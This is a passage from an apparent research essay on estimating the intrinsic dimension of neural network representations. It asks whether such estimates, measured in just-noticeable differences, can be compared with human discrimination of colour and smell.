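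*Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports that the estimated number of dimensions rises with the number of samples, but that the layer with the highest estimate stays the same. This consistency helps in comparing layers of one model, but not in comparing a layer with a person.

The estimate also depends on the metric. Suppose the toy network receives 10,000 inputs for which h1 and h2 vary independently between 0 and 1, giving an estimate of about 2. If we divide h2 by a million, no output changes, but the points now lie so close to a line that the estimate falls to about 1, even though the true dimension is still 2. Hadfield's conditions for a sensible estimator require the estimate to stay the same when we rotate the points or enlarge them equally in every direction, but not when we stretch them unevenly.

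### A matched comparison

A fair test would vary one thing, such as the colour of a plain patch, and keep the rest of the image and the question constant. The experimenter would then replace Euclidean distances with numbers of JNDs, either measured with an odd-one-out task or calculated from G. The two-neighbour method needs only a list of distances, so it also works with JND counts. In the toy network it would give a dimension of 1, because the network discriminates only differences in h1.

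Using JNDs also sets the scale for counting dimensions. If the patches span 40 JNDs in hue, 30 in brightness and only half a JND in saturation, saturation shouldn't count as a dimension for that network. The patches would need to be at least a few JNDs apart, so that variation too small for the network to detect doesn't raise the estimated number of dimensions.

Colour is a limited test case because an ordinary image file stores three numbers per pixel. The plain patches therefore form a three-dimensional set before they enter the network, and by Schulte and Rügamer's argument no later layer can have more dimensions. Finding three dimensions would show only that the network keeps what the file contains. Finding two would be more interesting, because the network would be discarding a difference that most people see. Smell would be a better test, since mixtures of hundreds of molecules can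 vary in far more ways than people are likely to discriminate.

Existing studies carry out parts of this comparison:

- *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) counted the directions that probes need to read the geometry of scenes, such as depth and the orientation of surfaces. In the image model DINOv2, eight directions supported these readings almost as well as all the directions together, up to layer 11. But the count comes from what probes can read, not from what the model discriminates.
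- *DeepNose* took 96 features from a network trained on molecules and compared them with the words people use for the same molecules' smells. It placed both sets in three dimensions and rotated one to match the other, so three was the researchers' choice and not a finding.
- Wurgaft and colleagues varied only the day of the week, but they assumed a one-dimensional curve when they fitted the loop of activations.

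### What the number can rule out

Suppose a matched test showed that a vision model's colour discriminations need three dimensions. A candidate with one dimension, such as a feature for brightness, could not be the model's colour space, because it would put many colours the model can tell apart at the same point. A candidate with five dimensions for the same patches would fail the zero-distance test, because it would separate colours the model can't tell apart.

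Both arguments need the intrinsic dimension rather than a count of principal components. If we counted components, we might reject a loop of hues for being two-dimensional when the discriminations need only one dimension.

A candidate with the right number of dimensions could still be wrong. Colour space and the physical space of a room, for example, both have three. In Llama, the days of the week and the ages each lie along a one-dimensional curve, but Sunday is next to Monday, while the youngest and oldest ages are at opposite ends. The true dimension passes the redescription test because no smooth, reversible redescription changes it. But such a redescription can change which of two shades is closer to a third, so the dimension alone doesn't determine which one is closer.
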